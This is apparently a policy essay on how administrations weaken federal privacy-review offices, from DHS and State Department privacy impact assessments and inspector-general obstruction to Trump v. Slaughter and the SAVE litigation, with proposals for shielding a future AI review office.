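This strategy takes its name from *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021), which defines it as the systematic undermining of an agency's ability to carry out the duties Congress gave it. An administration can do this by leaving jobs unfilled, going without permanent leaders, sidelining experts, moving money elsewhere, assigning busywork or damaging the agency's reputation. Ordinary deregulation targets a particular rule and usually has to follow a public procedure that a court can review. CEQ had to publish a notice and answer comments when it removed its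 NEPA rules, for example, but an administration can leave a job vacant without doing either.

Suppose an office has 12 reviewers who each handle ten cases a year. Four leave during a hiring freeze, and the secretary lends two more to another project. The remaining six now have 20 cases each, so they must let cases wait or spend half as long on each one. An outsider couldn't trace the weakened review to any one decision.

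Courts offer little help, according to Freeman and Jacobs. The main statute on agency procedure exempts matters of "agency management or personnel" from its rulemaking requirements, and it generally doesn't cover the president. Other laws protect the civil service, limit temporary appointments and restrict the president's power to withhold money, but all of them have workarounds. Presidents Nixon and Reagan used some of the same methods, so the problem predates the Trump administrations. Freeman and Jacobs conclude that only Congress can stop a president determined to use these methods.

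Their concept is hard to apply because motive is hard to establish. A secretary may have good reasons to shrink an overstaffed office, and at first the cut looks the same as sabotage. A drafter doesn't need to establish motive and can instead compare the number of cases with the number of people available to review them.

### Two departments and one technology

Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared how the State Department and DHS reviewed plans to use RFID chips, which a machine can read by radio without touching them. The State Department wanted to put the chips in US passports, and DHS wanted to put them in the arrival and departure forms of foreign visitors, as part of a border system called US-VISIT. Section 208 and Bolten's guidance applied to both departments, and neither faced much pressure over its PIAs from the White House,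 Congress or the courts. The study drew on the published PIAs, the public record and an interview with Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the first chief privacy officer at DHS.

State's seven-paragraph PIA did not mention RFID, although officials had been discussing "skimming", in which a stranger secretly reads the passport's chip, since January 2003. They didn't order tests until February 2005, several months after completing the PIA. After public criticism, State added shielding to the passport's cover, a locking code and encryption, and the rollout slipped by a year. State never reconsidered its choice of RFID.

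DHS wrote two PIAs for US-VISIT, of 8 and 33 pages. They described how data would move through the system and who could see it, and charted the threats to privacy and the measures against them. Kelly also met with privacy and immigration groups, whose comments influenced later PIAs and the design. The chip would hold only a number that pointed to a record in a DHS database. This work went beyond what the rules required, because Bolten had let agencies decide whether to write PIAs for data about foreigners. DHS dropped the chips in 2007 because they failed at their main purpose, which was to track who had left the country. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the scrutiny that came with the PIAs contributed to that decision.

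They offer three explanations for the difference:

- **Rank.** Congress had created Kelly's job by statute, and she reported directly to Secretary Tom Ridge, who supported her. At State, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, a position that stood empty for more than a year after its holder left in 2005.
- **Staff.** Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people with experience in government, and DHS had privacy officers in its operating units and in US-VISIT itself.
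- **An outside audience.** Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up an advisory committee of experts from business and universities. It met quarterly, chose its own topics, and made officials explain their decisions to people whose views they couldn't predict.

Two cases can't show which of these mattered most. DHS was also a new department whose habits were still forming, and much of the account of Kelly's influence comes from Kelly. Its strong office produced a good review of one prominent program, but the article reports that 76 percent of the DHS systems that needed a PIA lacked a complete or current one, the worst figure among the departments and agencies it names as laggards.

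The period after Kelly resigned is better evidence that the office matters, because the department and its review duty stayed the same. DHS left the job vacant for ten months. The next secretary, Michael Chertoff, created a central policy office that drew authority away from the privacy office. Kelly's successor, Hugo Teufel, had little experience of privacy policy beyond Privacy Act notices and records requests, and Bamberger and Mulligan describe him as less assertive about the office's authority. Much of Kelly's influence had come from her reputation and Ridge's support, which she could not pass on to a successor.

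The State Department now has a similar duty on paper. The U.S. Code's *Privacy and civil liberties officers* requires its secretary and the heads of several other departments to "designate" at least one senior officer for privacy and civil liberties. But a secretary can designate someone who already has another full-time job, an arrangement that had served State badly.

### What the law gives the DHS privacy office

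The DHS privacy officer is in a stronger position than the head of an office that a secretary set up. The US AI Safety Institute was such an office, and the Commerce Department could rename it in 2025 without asking Congress. Title 6 of the U.S. Code requires DHS to have a senior privacy official who reports directly to the secretary. This official can see any department records relevant to the job, open investigations, take sworn statements and report to Congress every year. A secretary who removes or transfers the official must promptly tell both houses of Congress why.

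The secretary controls nearly everything else. The law sets no qualifications or fixed term for the privacy officer and doesn't limit the grounds for removal. It doesn't mention the office's budget or staff size. The officer needs the secretary's approval for each subpoena, but must inform Congress if the secretary refuses, rewrites or ignores a request. The section doesn't reserve the sign-off on screening forms for the officer, which made it easier to delegate that authority to CBP in March 2025.

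The power to investigate is weaker than it looks, because the privacy officer must first refer any possible violation to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 30 days to decide whether to take the case. If the inspector general plans to take it but hasn't started after another 90 days, the privacy officer may investigate. The law has no provision for the privacy officer to take over a case that the inspector general starts but cannot finish.

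An inspector general's investigations can stall, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Oversight Reviews of DHS Immigration Enforcement Programs and Operations* (2026) shows. In February 2026, the DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, announced eight reviews, including one of how the department manages biometrics and personal data. In March, he told Congress that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office's work and listed ten investigations in which leaders had withheld or restricted access to records. DHS's general counsel had rejected the complaint in advance, writing that any such notice to Congress would be in "bad faith". In April, NBC News reported that the office had paused about 85 percent of its audits and reviews because a partial government shutdown had cut off its funding. If a referred case stalled for either reason, the privacy officer would still be unable to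 take it up.

Congress also tried to stop other officials from editing the privacy officer's reports. A 2007 law requires the officer to send reports to Congress "without any prior comment or amendment" by anyone else at DHS or the White House budget office. In *Constitutionality of the Direct Reporting Requirement in Section 802(e)(1)* (2008), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that officials could review the drafts and comment on them. It also concluded that the law would be unconstitutional if it prevented the privacy officer from making changes the president's reviewers wanted. In March 2008, seven months after President Bush signed the law, DHS told Congress that it would not enforce the clause.

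The opinion also describes what Congress gave up to pass the law. The House had voted for a five-year term and for subpoenas without the secretary's approval, but the Senate removed both after the White House objected. The Senate kept the clause on direct reports, which the executive branch then declined to follow. A drafter should expect any administration to repeat the opinion's argument, even though the opinion isn't a court ruling.

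### The record since 2025

The career CBP officials who objected to labeling PTAs as drafts were reportedly reassigned in early 2026. A secretary doesn't have to prove misconduct to reassign an official, and the colleagues who remain learn that objecting can lose them their posts. The duty to explain a removal to Congress covers only the department's chief privacy officer, so DHS did not have to report these reassignments. They also show a weakness in one arrangement that worked for Kelly, placing privacy staff inside operating agencies. Those staff can influence a system early, but the agency's leaders have more power over their careers.

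DHS made a much larger cut in March 2025, when it moved to dismiss nearly all of the roughly 150 people in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates complaints against the department. DHS said the office had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue to perform the duties the law required. A statute that requires only an officer and a list of functions allows that response, because it doesn't set a minimum number of staff. The privacy office is vulnerable to the same kind of cut.

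The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs from outside the agencies that run them, was even easier to disable. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member. Without a quorum, the board could no longer act as a board, so it also could not add agencies to the list of those required to have a senior privacy officer.

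Reviews can also lapse without anyone intending it. Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Systems Missed Required Privacy Reviews* (2026) describes an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The auditors sampled 55 of the 247 systems that held personal information and found that nine had missed required annual privacy risk assessments. If the sample is representative, about 40 of the 247 had missed them.

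Officials at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, could not explain the gaps because the people who had run the privacy program had left. The Federal Aviation Administration still had a chief privacy officer, who told the auditors that the managers of its air traffic organization had not made the work "a funded priority". The gaps were in yearly checks rather than reviews before launch, although a national consumer complaint database had also missed its PTAs.

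The lapses date from fiscal years 2022 to 2024, so the staff cuts of 2025 did not cause them. They fit an older pattern of staffing problems. In 2022, GAO reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed had trouble keeping privacy staff. A mandate that guards only against a hostile president would not protect a reviewing office from the more ordinary danger of losing a few experienced people and not replacing them.

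The offices that might catch such lapses are shrinking too. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had lost 19 percent of its staff since the end of 2024, according to a count by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). The Education Department's inspector general reported that layoffs had hindered work required by Congress. An acting inspector general there seems to have lost the job over that report (Newhouse, 2026, *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*).

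### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress's standard way to protect officials from the president used to be a commission whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could remove only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ended that protection for the FTC by six votes to three. President Trump had fired two FTC commissioners in March 2025 without citing any of the causes listed in the law. The Court held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will the people who exercise it. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. In a separate case the same day, it upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors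 because of that institution's distinct history.

An AI reviewing office that can block a company's release, fine developers or issue binding rules would almost certainly fall under this ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court treated regulating private conduct, deciding cases within an agency and suing on the government's behalf as executive power. The president could therefore fire the head of such an office at any time, whatever its statute said.

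The ruling is less clear about an office that only tests models and reports what it finds. The Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power and accepted that some offices may not hold any. The director of a testing-only office would have a better claim to protection, but the office would have to give up the power to stop anything. Sponsors would lose more than they gained if they weakened the office in the hope that a court might later protect its director.

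The Court also didn't rule on removal protections for "inferior officers", who work under a department head, or for civil servants. Older cases let Congress limit the removal of some inferior officers appointed by a department head. But the Congressional Research Service thinks that *Slaughter* puts this in question and may also affect civil service protections. A career reviewer probably has more protection than a commissioner for now, but that may not last.

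In Lewis's data, agencies with fixed terms and party limits tended to last longer, but all of them operated while *Humphrey's Executor* was still law. After *Slaughter*, a new commission with the same features may not last as long, because a president can remove the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. The DHS privacy officer never had any protection against removal, so the ruling did not make that post less secure.

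Congress can still control procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. A rule that no system may launch without a written finding would still bind whoever replaces a fired director. Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote, or make the director's appointment subject to Senate approval. A quorum rule is risky for a reviewing body, as the privacy board's experience shows, because a president can stop reviews by firing members. Requiring a quorum only for granting waivers would be safer, because an empty board could not grant any.

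### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects | How an administration can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Continuity past an election | Fire the director early |
| Career head | Experience and independence from campaigns | Reassign the official |
| Funding by fees | Income during a budget dispute | Freeze hiring or leave the money unspent |
| Minimum staffing | A number that outsiders can check | Fill the posts with novices or assign them other work |
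| Reports straight to Congress | Early warning of trouble | Edit the reports or send them late |
| Second reviewer outside the agency | A check that the secretary doesn't control | Withhold the records |

A fixed term is still worth having, because it makes an early dismissal conspicuous even where it can't prevent one. Requiring advance notice adds only a little protection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A succession rule would do more. If the director leaves, the most senior career reviewer should take over automatically until a permanent successor arrives. That would have covered the ten months after Kelly's departure, and it would prevent a secretary from installing a temporary director who approves everything.

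It is hard to decide whether a career official or a political appointee should head the office. Peter Swire, who was President Clinton's chief counselor for privacy, argued that a political appointee can speak up for privacy more effectively than a career official, both inside the administration and in public. Kelly's success and the lower standing of the State Department's career privacy staff support his view. The best arrangement is probably to have a political director with access to the secretary, and a career deputy who signs the reviews. The duty to explain removals to Congress should then cover the deputy and the other reviewers, and it should apply to transfers as well.

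Fees can keep an office running through a government shutdown if the law lets it spend them without a yearly vote in Congress. The office should charge each developer an annual fee rather than a fee per approval, so that it earns nothing extra by approving a product. Congress might still respond by cutting the office's ordinary budget. When it let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies for reviews, it guarded against this by allowing the fees only if the agency also spends a minimum amount of ordinary funding on the same work. For AI that agencies buy for themselves, a fixed share of each project's budget should be set aside for the review, and managers shouldn't be able to spend it on anything else. This rule would have prevented managers at the Federal Aviation Administration from leaving the work unfunded.

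The law should set a minimum number of staff that rises with the workload, for example one qualified reviewer for every ten open cases. If the office falls below that minimum, waiting cases should go to the second reviewer after 60 days, with the cost charged to the first office. A secretary who understaffed the office would then lose control of its cases, but the reviews would continue. If every release had to wait instead, companies would have a reason to lobby for more reviewers, but after a year of delays they might lobby for repeal.

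Reports to Congress take few resources and are worth requiring, but given the 2008 opinion, a drafter should assume that the White House will edit them. Conclusions are easier to soften than numbers, so the law should require each report to include counts of the office's reviewers, its open cases and the systems launched without a finished review.

The second reviewer is the most valuable of the six and the hardest to get right. It could be an office that answers to Congress and whose director the president can't fire. But Congress can close such an office, as it did in 1995 when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had 143 full-time staff. Agencies can also refuse to cooperate. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports on an attempt to check whether six agencies had protected their data from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump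 had given broad access to federal systems.

After 18 months, GAO could not determine whether the data had been safe. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information, and that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with it. Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate at all, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

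GAO had to request those records from agencies that had already given DOGE access and had little to gain by answering. An AI mandate can instead require the developer or agency to send its file to both reviewers on the same day, and make any sign-off invalid until the second reviewer confirms that its copy is complete. Withholding records would then delay the developer's or agency's own launch.

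## Publishing reviews and keeping count of them

A second reviewer with a complete copy of the file can catch a bad sign-off, but only if that reviewer looks for one. Publishing the review lets anyone look, including the people the system will affect.

Outsiders can use a PIA to get more information, as EPIC did with ICE's 2020 PIA on facial recognition. The PIA listed the sources that agents could search, mentioned training materials still to come, and disclosed that ICE used commercial vendors. EPIC requested records based on those details, sued when ICE didn't respond, and eventually got thousands of pages of new documents. The Postal Inspection Service had no PIA for a program that used face recognition and social media tools to track protests in 2020 and 2021, and the public learned of the program only because someone leaked its existence to a journalist.

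A published review also puts an agency's promises on record. In a 2024 PIA, the Secret Service wrote that its investigations office "does not use facial recognition technology to surveil the public". Less than two years later, the agency was field-testing a face-recognition app called Sentry, which could conflict with that PIA, according to Biometric Update's *Secret Service tests mobile FRT app as federal biometric policing expands*. The agency had not published a separate PIA for Sentry. The 2024 PIA isn't enough to tell whether the app breaks the promise, but without it few outsiders would have known about the promise.

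### What "if practicable" allows

Section 208 requires an agency to publish a PIA "if practicable", after its chief information officer or an equivalent official has reviewed it. A separate clause lets the agency change or skip publication for security reasons, or to protect classified, sensitive or private information.

Each agency decides for itself whether publishing a PIA is practicable. Read literally, "if practicable" should excuse almost nothing, since any agency can post a PDF. The law also sets no deadline for publication, so an agency can finish a PIA before launch and post it a year later. An agency that withholds a PIA doesn't have to disclose that it exists or explain why it is secret.

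The executive branch has not tightened the wording. OMB's *E-Government Act Section 208 Implementation Guidance*, attached to Bolten's 2003 memo, tells agencies to make PIAs public "in general". According to an archived Department of Justice web page, an agency may withhold a PIA when it decides "in its discretion" that publication would raise security concerns. The statute's clause doesn't mention discretion.

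Before Bolten had issued any rules, the Route Fifty column *Are e-gov act's privacy reviews a hollow demand?* (January 2003) pointed out that the public had no role while an agency prepared a PIA. It also warned that privacy oversight by OMB "seems doomed to failure".

Agencies can also publish reviews in ways that tell readers little. In 2024 EPIC found that the Postal Service posted only a list of its PIAs and made readers file a records request for each one. Parts of the Justice Department listed systems without dates, so readers couldn't tell current assessments from obsolete ones. When ICE finally published a PIA for its ankle-monitor program, the document called the contractor the "ATD Servicer" throughout and never named the company.

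### What the Helix assessment disclosed and left out

The Secret Service's assessment of Helix, which DHS published in July 2026, is more candid than many. In it, the agency disclosed that the cameras also film people on nearby streets and sidewalks and in nearby parks. It acknowledged that Helix could reveal patterns in people's movements and that it could not fully remove the risk of false matches. It also acknowledged that people in the footage probably couldn't access their data and had no direct way to contest how the system used it.

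The assessment limits face recognition to "people of interest", whom a Secret Service division adds to the system by hand, but it doesn't define the term precisely. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked FedScoop whether showing up to a protest would be enough. The omission is serious because Helix could identify a short list of suspects or much of a demonstration, depending on the definition. The Secret Service also wrote that it logs what its staff do in the system, but it didn't explain how anyone will audit the logs.

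A reader also can't tell whether the assessment came in time. An April 2025 appendix to DHS's department-wide PIA for surveillance cameras listed Helix as the new name of the Crown CCTV system, according to HSToday's *DHS Privacy Assessment Reveals Scope of Secret Service HELIX Surveillance System*. The Secret Service had used Crown CCTV's cameras in a face-recognition pilot at the White House in 2018. A system named Helix therefore existed about 15 months before it had its own PIA.

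The Secret Service said it wrote the new PIA because Helix links and analyzes data from several sources, which affects privacy more than the original collections did. The assessment was more than a year late if Helix could already do that in April 2025, but on time if the Secret Service switched on those functions after July 2026. One line giving the date of first use would have shown which was true.

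### What a count of PIAs can prove

DHS's figures on its PIAs measure different things in different years, but together they give a rough history. Bamberger and Mulligan reported the earliest figure in 2008. The next comes from an annual report to Congress that appears to cover 2012–13, which the Government Technology & Services Coalition summarized in *DHS Releases Privacy Office's Annual Report to Congress*. Nextgov's *DHS Beats Government Privacy Average* (2018) took its figure from a DHS mid-year report, and FedScoop counted the changes to DHS's web pages in 2026.

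| Period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2008 | 24 percent | Systems needing a PIA that had a complete and current one |
| About 2012–13 | 87 | PIAs the Privacy Office approved in one reporting period |
| September 2017 | 98 percent | Systems needing a PIA that had one |
| January to about early August 2026 | 3 new, 1 updated, 4 retired | Changes to DHS's public web pages |

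At the 2026 pace, DHS would post about seven new or updated PIAs in a full year, less than a tenth of the earlier number. Apart from Helix, the new PIAs covered a customs trade-data program and an airport access program for flight crews. DHS had not updated its page of PIAs on AI and data analytics since April 2025. Its AI inventory grew to 205 uses in the meantime, so a lull in new technology probably doesn't explain the drop.

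Other explanations are more plausible. A department that already has PIAs for 98 percent of its systems needs fewer first-time assessments than one starting from 24 percent. DHS can also add a new system to the appendix of an old PIA, as it did with Helix in 2025, which leaves the number of PIAs unchanged. The figures also aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one counts approvals and the later one would miss any PIA that DHS approved but withheld.

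The low count is good evidence that DHS is telling the public much less, but it isn't enough on its own to prove that DHS is reviewing less. SAVE and Mobile Fortify both went into use without an up-to-date assessment, which makes it more likely that DHS is reviewing less too.

Unlike a count of reviews, the percentage accounts for the number of systems that need one. In 2017, DHS's percentage was well above the 77 percent that other major agencies had averaged the year before. But the agency decides which systems belong in the calculation and which ones count as covered. Suppose a department launches 40 systems. Its officials decide that ten need no PIA, write new PIAs for three, and find that old PIAs cover the other 27. The department can then report 100 percent coverage, or 30 out of 30 systems, even if all 27 findings are wrong. Mobile Fortify would have counted as covered. A reader who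 wants to know whether the reviews are real should ask to see the findings that old PIAs cover new systems.

### Failures before 2025

In 2020 the DHS inspector general found that the Privacy Office had no controls to ensure that components completed the required privacy documents, according to Biometric Update's *Is data privacy a priority for DHS?*. That casts some doubt on the 98 percent figure from three years earlier. The inspector general also found that 51 percent of staff at DHS headquarters had not taken their mandatory privacy training in 2019. DHS accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included scheduling regular reviews of PTAs and PIAs.

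In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that three of the department's agencies (CBP, ICE and the Secret Service) had used phone-location data from commercial sellers without approved privacy impact assessments (PIAs). CBP had also failed to account for the main risk of this data, that it can be used to identify and track individuals.

The problem extended beyond DHS. In GAO's 2022 review, only six of 24 agencies said they always started PIAs early enough. Only half of the 24 agencies said they could regularly hold staff accountable for late PIAs, and one said it never could. GAO had criticized DHS as far back as 2007 for finishing and publishing PIAs late.

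These findings date from the Bush, first Trump and Biden administrations, so the officials who took over in 2025 inherited a weak system. Most of the earlier failures involved lateness or poor supervision. In December 2025, DHS went further and made its screening forms secret by default.

### The order to call every screening form a draft

On December 3, 2025, the DHS Privacy Office ordered staff to mark all future PTAs as "draft", "pre-decisional" and "deliberative", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, citing *WIRED*. The labels refer to an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act that lets agencies withhold internal discussion leading up to a decision. DHS had previously published PTAs or released them with redactions. Internal messages indicated that the order was meant to stop the releases altogether.

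It is hard to call a PTA a draft once officials have signed it and acted on it. The 2024 PTA for the web form on computer break-ins allowed the system to run for three years under existing PIAs, with no further decision due in that time. DHS has a better argument for calling a PTA a draft when officials find that the system needs a new PIA, because the PTA is then a step toward another document. When they find that no new PIA is needed, the PTA is the decision, and the public gets nothing else to read.

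DHS has denied wrongdoing. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at EPIC, told *WIRED* that the law calls for narrow redactions rather than wholesale secrecy. The "draft" label alone shouldn't decide the matter in court. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let an agency withhold draft opinions about endangered species, but said the exemption would not protect a decision that was final in practice but called a draft. To make that argument against DHS, a requester has to sue, and the system may run for years before a judge rules.

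The PTAs for SAVE and Mobile Fortify give some reason to doubt the usual defense of the exemption, which is that officials write more honestly in private. Officials wrote both PTAs before the order, when staff knew that DHS might release them, and still admitted serious problems, though nobody can tell what they left out.

If the order had come a year earlier, 404 Media might never have obtained the Mobile Fortify PTA, and the public might not have learned which old documents were supposed to cover the app.

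### Writing a stronger duty to publish

EPIC asked OMB in 2024 to bar agencies from activating any system without a PIA. An AI mandate should go further and forbid release until the review has been public for a fixed period, such as 14 days. An agency or developer that published its review late would then delay its own release, whereas section 208 lets an agency benefit from publishing late.

Developers will reasonably object that two weeks' notice reveals their plans to competitors. A law could instead require publication by the day of release. Outsiders would lose the chance to raise problems beforehand, but the review could no longer appear a year late.

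Some findings should stay secret. A report explaining how a model helped design a dangerous virus, for example, would itself be dangerous. The developer could publish the result and an outline of the method, and send the full report to both reviewing offices. It should give a reason for each omission from the public version. Except for classified systems, the law shouldn't allow anyone to hide a review's existence, date or conclusion.

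EPIC also proposed that OMB run a single searchable database of PIAs, modeled on regulations.gov, where agencies post proposed rules. Section 208 already requires agencies to send OMB the PIA for each system they request funding for, so OMB should have many of the documents. A register for AI needs an entry for every system the reviewing office screens, even if the screening ends in an exemption. Each entry should give the version reviewed and the dates of screening, sign-off, publication and first use, so that a missing launch date like Helix's would show up as a blank field. DHS retired more PIAs than it added in the first seven months of 2026, so entries should stay online after a system or its review is retired.

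An agency can still leave a system off the register. The best protection is a second list that another office keeps for a different purpose, such as a record of contracts or the yearly AI inventory. If the inventory has 205 systems and the register has 180, an outsider can start with the 25 missing from the register.

Officials should also have to publish a reason each time they decide that a system needs no review. EPIC wanted every agency to write PTAs and release them soon after completion. A paragraph would be enough for most systems, provided it names the exclusion or older review that the official relied on. Officials will be tempted to paste the same paragraph into every entry, but with a searchable register, a reporter could find out in a few minutes, for example, that an agency had used one 2019 assessment to clear 27 systems.

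## Giving someone the power to enforce the review

A reporter can reveal that a review is missing, but only someone with legal power can make an agency or company stop and do it. Section 208 contains no right to sue, so anyone who wants a court to enforce it has to use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law for challenging federal agencies. The APA lets a court order an agency to take a legally required action it has failed to take, or set aside an unlawful one. To have standing, the plaintiff must first show a concrete injury that the agency caused and that a court order would probably repair.

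### The suits over missing PIAs

In 2017 a presidential commission on election integrity asked every state for its publicly available voter records, including names, addresses, birth dates, party membership and voting history since 2006. Nobody had written a privacy impact assessment (PIA), and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued to stop the collection until somebody did. The trial judge thought EPIC had standing but ruled against it because the commission only gave advice, and so was probably not an "agency" that the court could order to write a PIA. On appeal, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity*, the D.C. Circuit held that EPIC had not shown standing and did not decide whether the commission was an agency.

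A group that sues over missing information has to show that a law, as the group reads it, entitles it to the information, and that going without the information causes the kind of harm Congress wanted to prevent. EPIC failed on the second point. Section 208's stated purpose is to protect "the privacy of personal information", and the court concluded that Congress meant to protect the people whose data an agency collects. Here those people were voters, and EPIC, as an organization, isn't a voter. EPIC wanted the PIA so that it could inform the public, but the court held that section 208 does not protect that interest. The court also didn't count the money EPIC had spent on records requests as harm, calling it "a self-inflicted budgetary choice".

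The ruling also creates a problem for anyone who asks a court to halt a project. An agency needs a PIA only if it plans to collect data. If the court stopped the collection, no PIA would be required, and EPIC still would not get the information it said it was missing.

EPIC tried again in 2018, after the Commerce Department announced a citizenship question for the 2020 census. According to EPIC, none of the PIAs for the systems that would hold the answers assessed the risks of asking the question. In February 2019 a trial judge agreed that the Census Bureau needed PIAs covering citizenship data, but gave it until the first questionnaires were mailed in 2020. A PIA finished that day would have been lawful but useless, because the Bureau would already have printed the question.

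The appeals court then ordered the judge to dismiss the census case for lack of standing. It held that section 208 does not "vest a general right of information in the public". This time EPIC had also sued on behalf of its members, but had not identified a concrete injury to any of them, according to Justia's summary of *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. US Department of Commerce* (2019). Another judge later dismissed EPIC's suit over the Postal Inspection Service's protest-tracking program for the same reason.

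These rulings leave almost nobody able to enforce section 208. The people it protects often don't know that an agency is collecting their data, because the PIA that would have told them doesn't exist. The organizations that do know can't sue on their own behalf.

The suits may have had some effect. EPIC says the 2017 case led the commission to suspend its data collection and delete what it had, although only Arkansas had sent any data and the commission deleted it unopened. EPIC has done better with suits under the Freedom of Information Act, where being refused a request is enough of an injury to sue. It obtained unpublished FBI assessments of facial recognition through one suit, and learned through another that the Drug Enforcement Administration had no PIA for its license plate readers.

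### How the SAVE plaintiffs won

A suit over SAVE got much further. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, federal district judge Sooknanan (2026) threw out the 2025 overhaul of the system on June 22, 2026. EPIC was again a plaintiff, but the case rested on injuries to members of the League of Women Voters.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give state and local officials a way to check voters' citizenship. On May 15 DHS and the Social Security Administration (SSA) signed an agreement to connect SAVE to Social Security records, and a week later they launched the new version. Before the launch, neither agency published the system of records notice that the Privacy Act requires at least 30 days before a new use of such records. DHS knew the procedure, having published at least eight earlier notices for SAVE. In court, the government would not say whether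 the Privacy Act applied to the changes, but it conceded that if the Act did apply, the changes were substantial enough to need a notice.

The evidence included DHS's own screening forms, both the July PTA and the September 2025 one that found SAVE "not in compliance". The forms also included a warning that flaws in the Social Security data "could cause incomplete or false results". Immigrants who get a Social Security number and later become citizens don't have to tell SSA promptly, so its records may still list them as foreigners.

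The judge could read these PTAs because they were in the administrative record, the file of documents behind an agency's decision. Agencies generally leave deliberative documents out of that file. DHS's December 2025 order to label every PTA "deliberative" could therefore keep the same kind of evidence from future plaintiffs.

DHS finally published a notice on October 31, 2025, and SSA followed on November 12, both after a hearing on the plaintiffs' request for emergency relief. DHS's notice put the modified system into effect on the day of publication. It invited comments until December 1, and the new uses of the data took effect that day regardless of the comments.

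Sooknanan held that these notices came too late, because the statute requires notice before the new use and the launch had happened five months earlier. Courts in Washington had sometimes excused a late comment period if the agency still had an open mind. The government argued that a 2020 Supreme Court ruling had abolished this open-mind test. Sooknanan replied that this would only weaken the government's position, because without the test's excuse for lateness, an agency would have to suspend the program while the public commented. The judge also refused to consider reasons that the agencies first gave in the fall for a decision they had made in May.

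The overhaul broke the law in four ways, according to the ruling:

- The Social Security Act makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential. The government never argued that the sharing complied with that rule, only that other laws allowed it and that the plaintiffs couldn't sue over it.
- The Privacy Act forbids agencies to share records without consent, with exceptions such as uses compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected them. SSA had collected its records to administer benefits and track permission to work, not to check voters.
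- The agencies skipped the Privacy Act's 30 days of notice and comment.
- The decision was arbitrary under the APA, partly because the agencies had not considered people who never updated their Social Security records and had no reason to think it mattered.

DHS had also launched the changes without an updated PIA, but Section 208 was not among the grounds. Two older laws that limit what agencies may do with data gave the plaintiffs a stronger legal basis than a requirement to write a study.

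The League had standing because its members had suffered actual harm. The judge compared the disclosure of their data to wrongs that courts have long recognized, such as prying into private affairs, breaking a confidence and defamation. Voters were also harmed. Texas had asked four naturalized citizens to prove their citizenship and canceled some of their registrations. In Travis County, a quarter of the people whom SAVE flagged as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship, a figure Texas did not dispute.

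These injuries also supported the claim about the missing notice. A person denied a procedural protection doesn't have to prove that it would have changed the agency's decision, but does need a concrete interest that the decision affects.

The review is supposed to prevent harm, so it is discouraging that the plaintiffs won only after voters had been harmed. In November 2025 Sooknanan refused to suspend the overhaul because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through SAVE, and the wrongful cancellations gave the plaintiffs the evidence they had lacked. They won 13 months after the launch.

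### The Supreme Court's stay

The victory didn't last. The Department of Justice filed its *Notice of Appeal* (2026) three days after the ruling. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the order, largely because the government had raised its main arguments only after losing. But on September 25, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), a majority of the Supreme Court let DHS use the modified system again while the appeal continues.

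The Court accepted that the plaintiffs probably have standing because one League member, a naturalized citizen in Louisiana, would likely have had to produce more proof of citizenship. Having to take steps to avoid harm is itself an injury. The stay helps future plaintiffs on standing.

The plaintiffs' problem was a 1996 immigration law that forbids officials to restrict the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, "[n]otwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". The Court read this as permission for DHS to request and receive the data, which probably overrides the confidentiality rules in the other two acts. Sooknanan had read it as a ban on obstruction that authorizes nothing, and had pointed out that the Justice Department took a similar view in a 1999 opinion. The 1996 law also allowed SSA to confirm Social Security numbers for a small employment program,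 under strict limits. Those limits would have made little sense if another section already allowed SSA to share everything.

The Court's reading is a plausible answer to the claims about confidentiality but a weaker one to the claim about notice, because waiting 30 days would have delayed the sharing without forbidding it. The government can reply that the 1996 law bars officials from restricting the exchange "in any way", and that a delay is a restriction.

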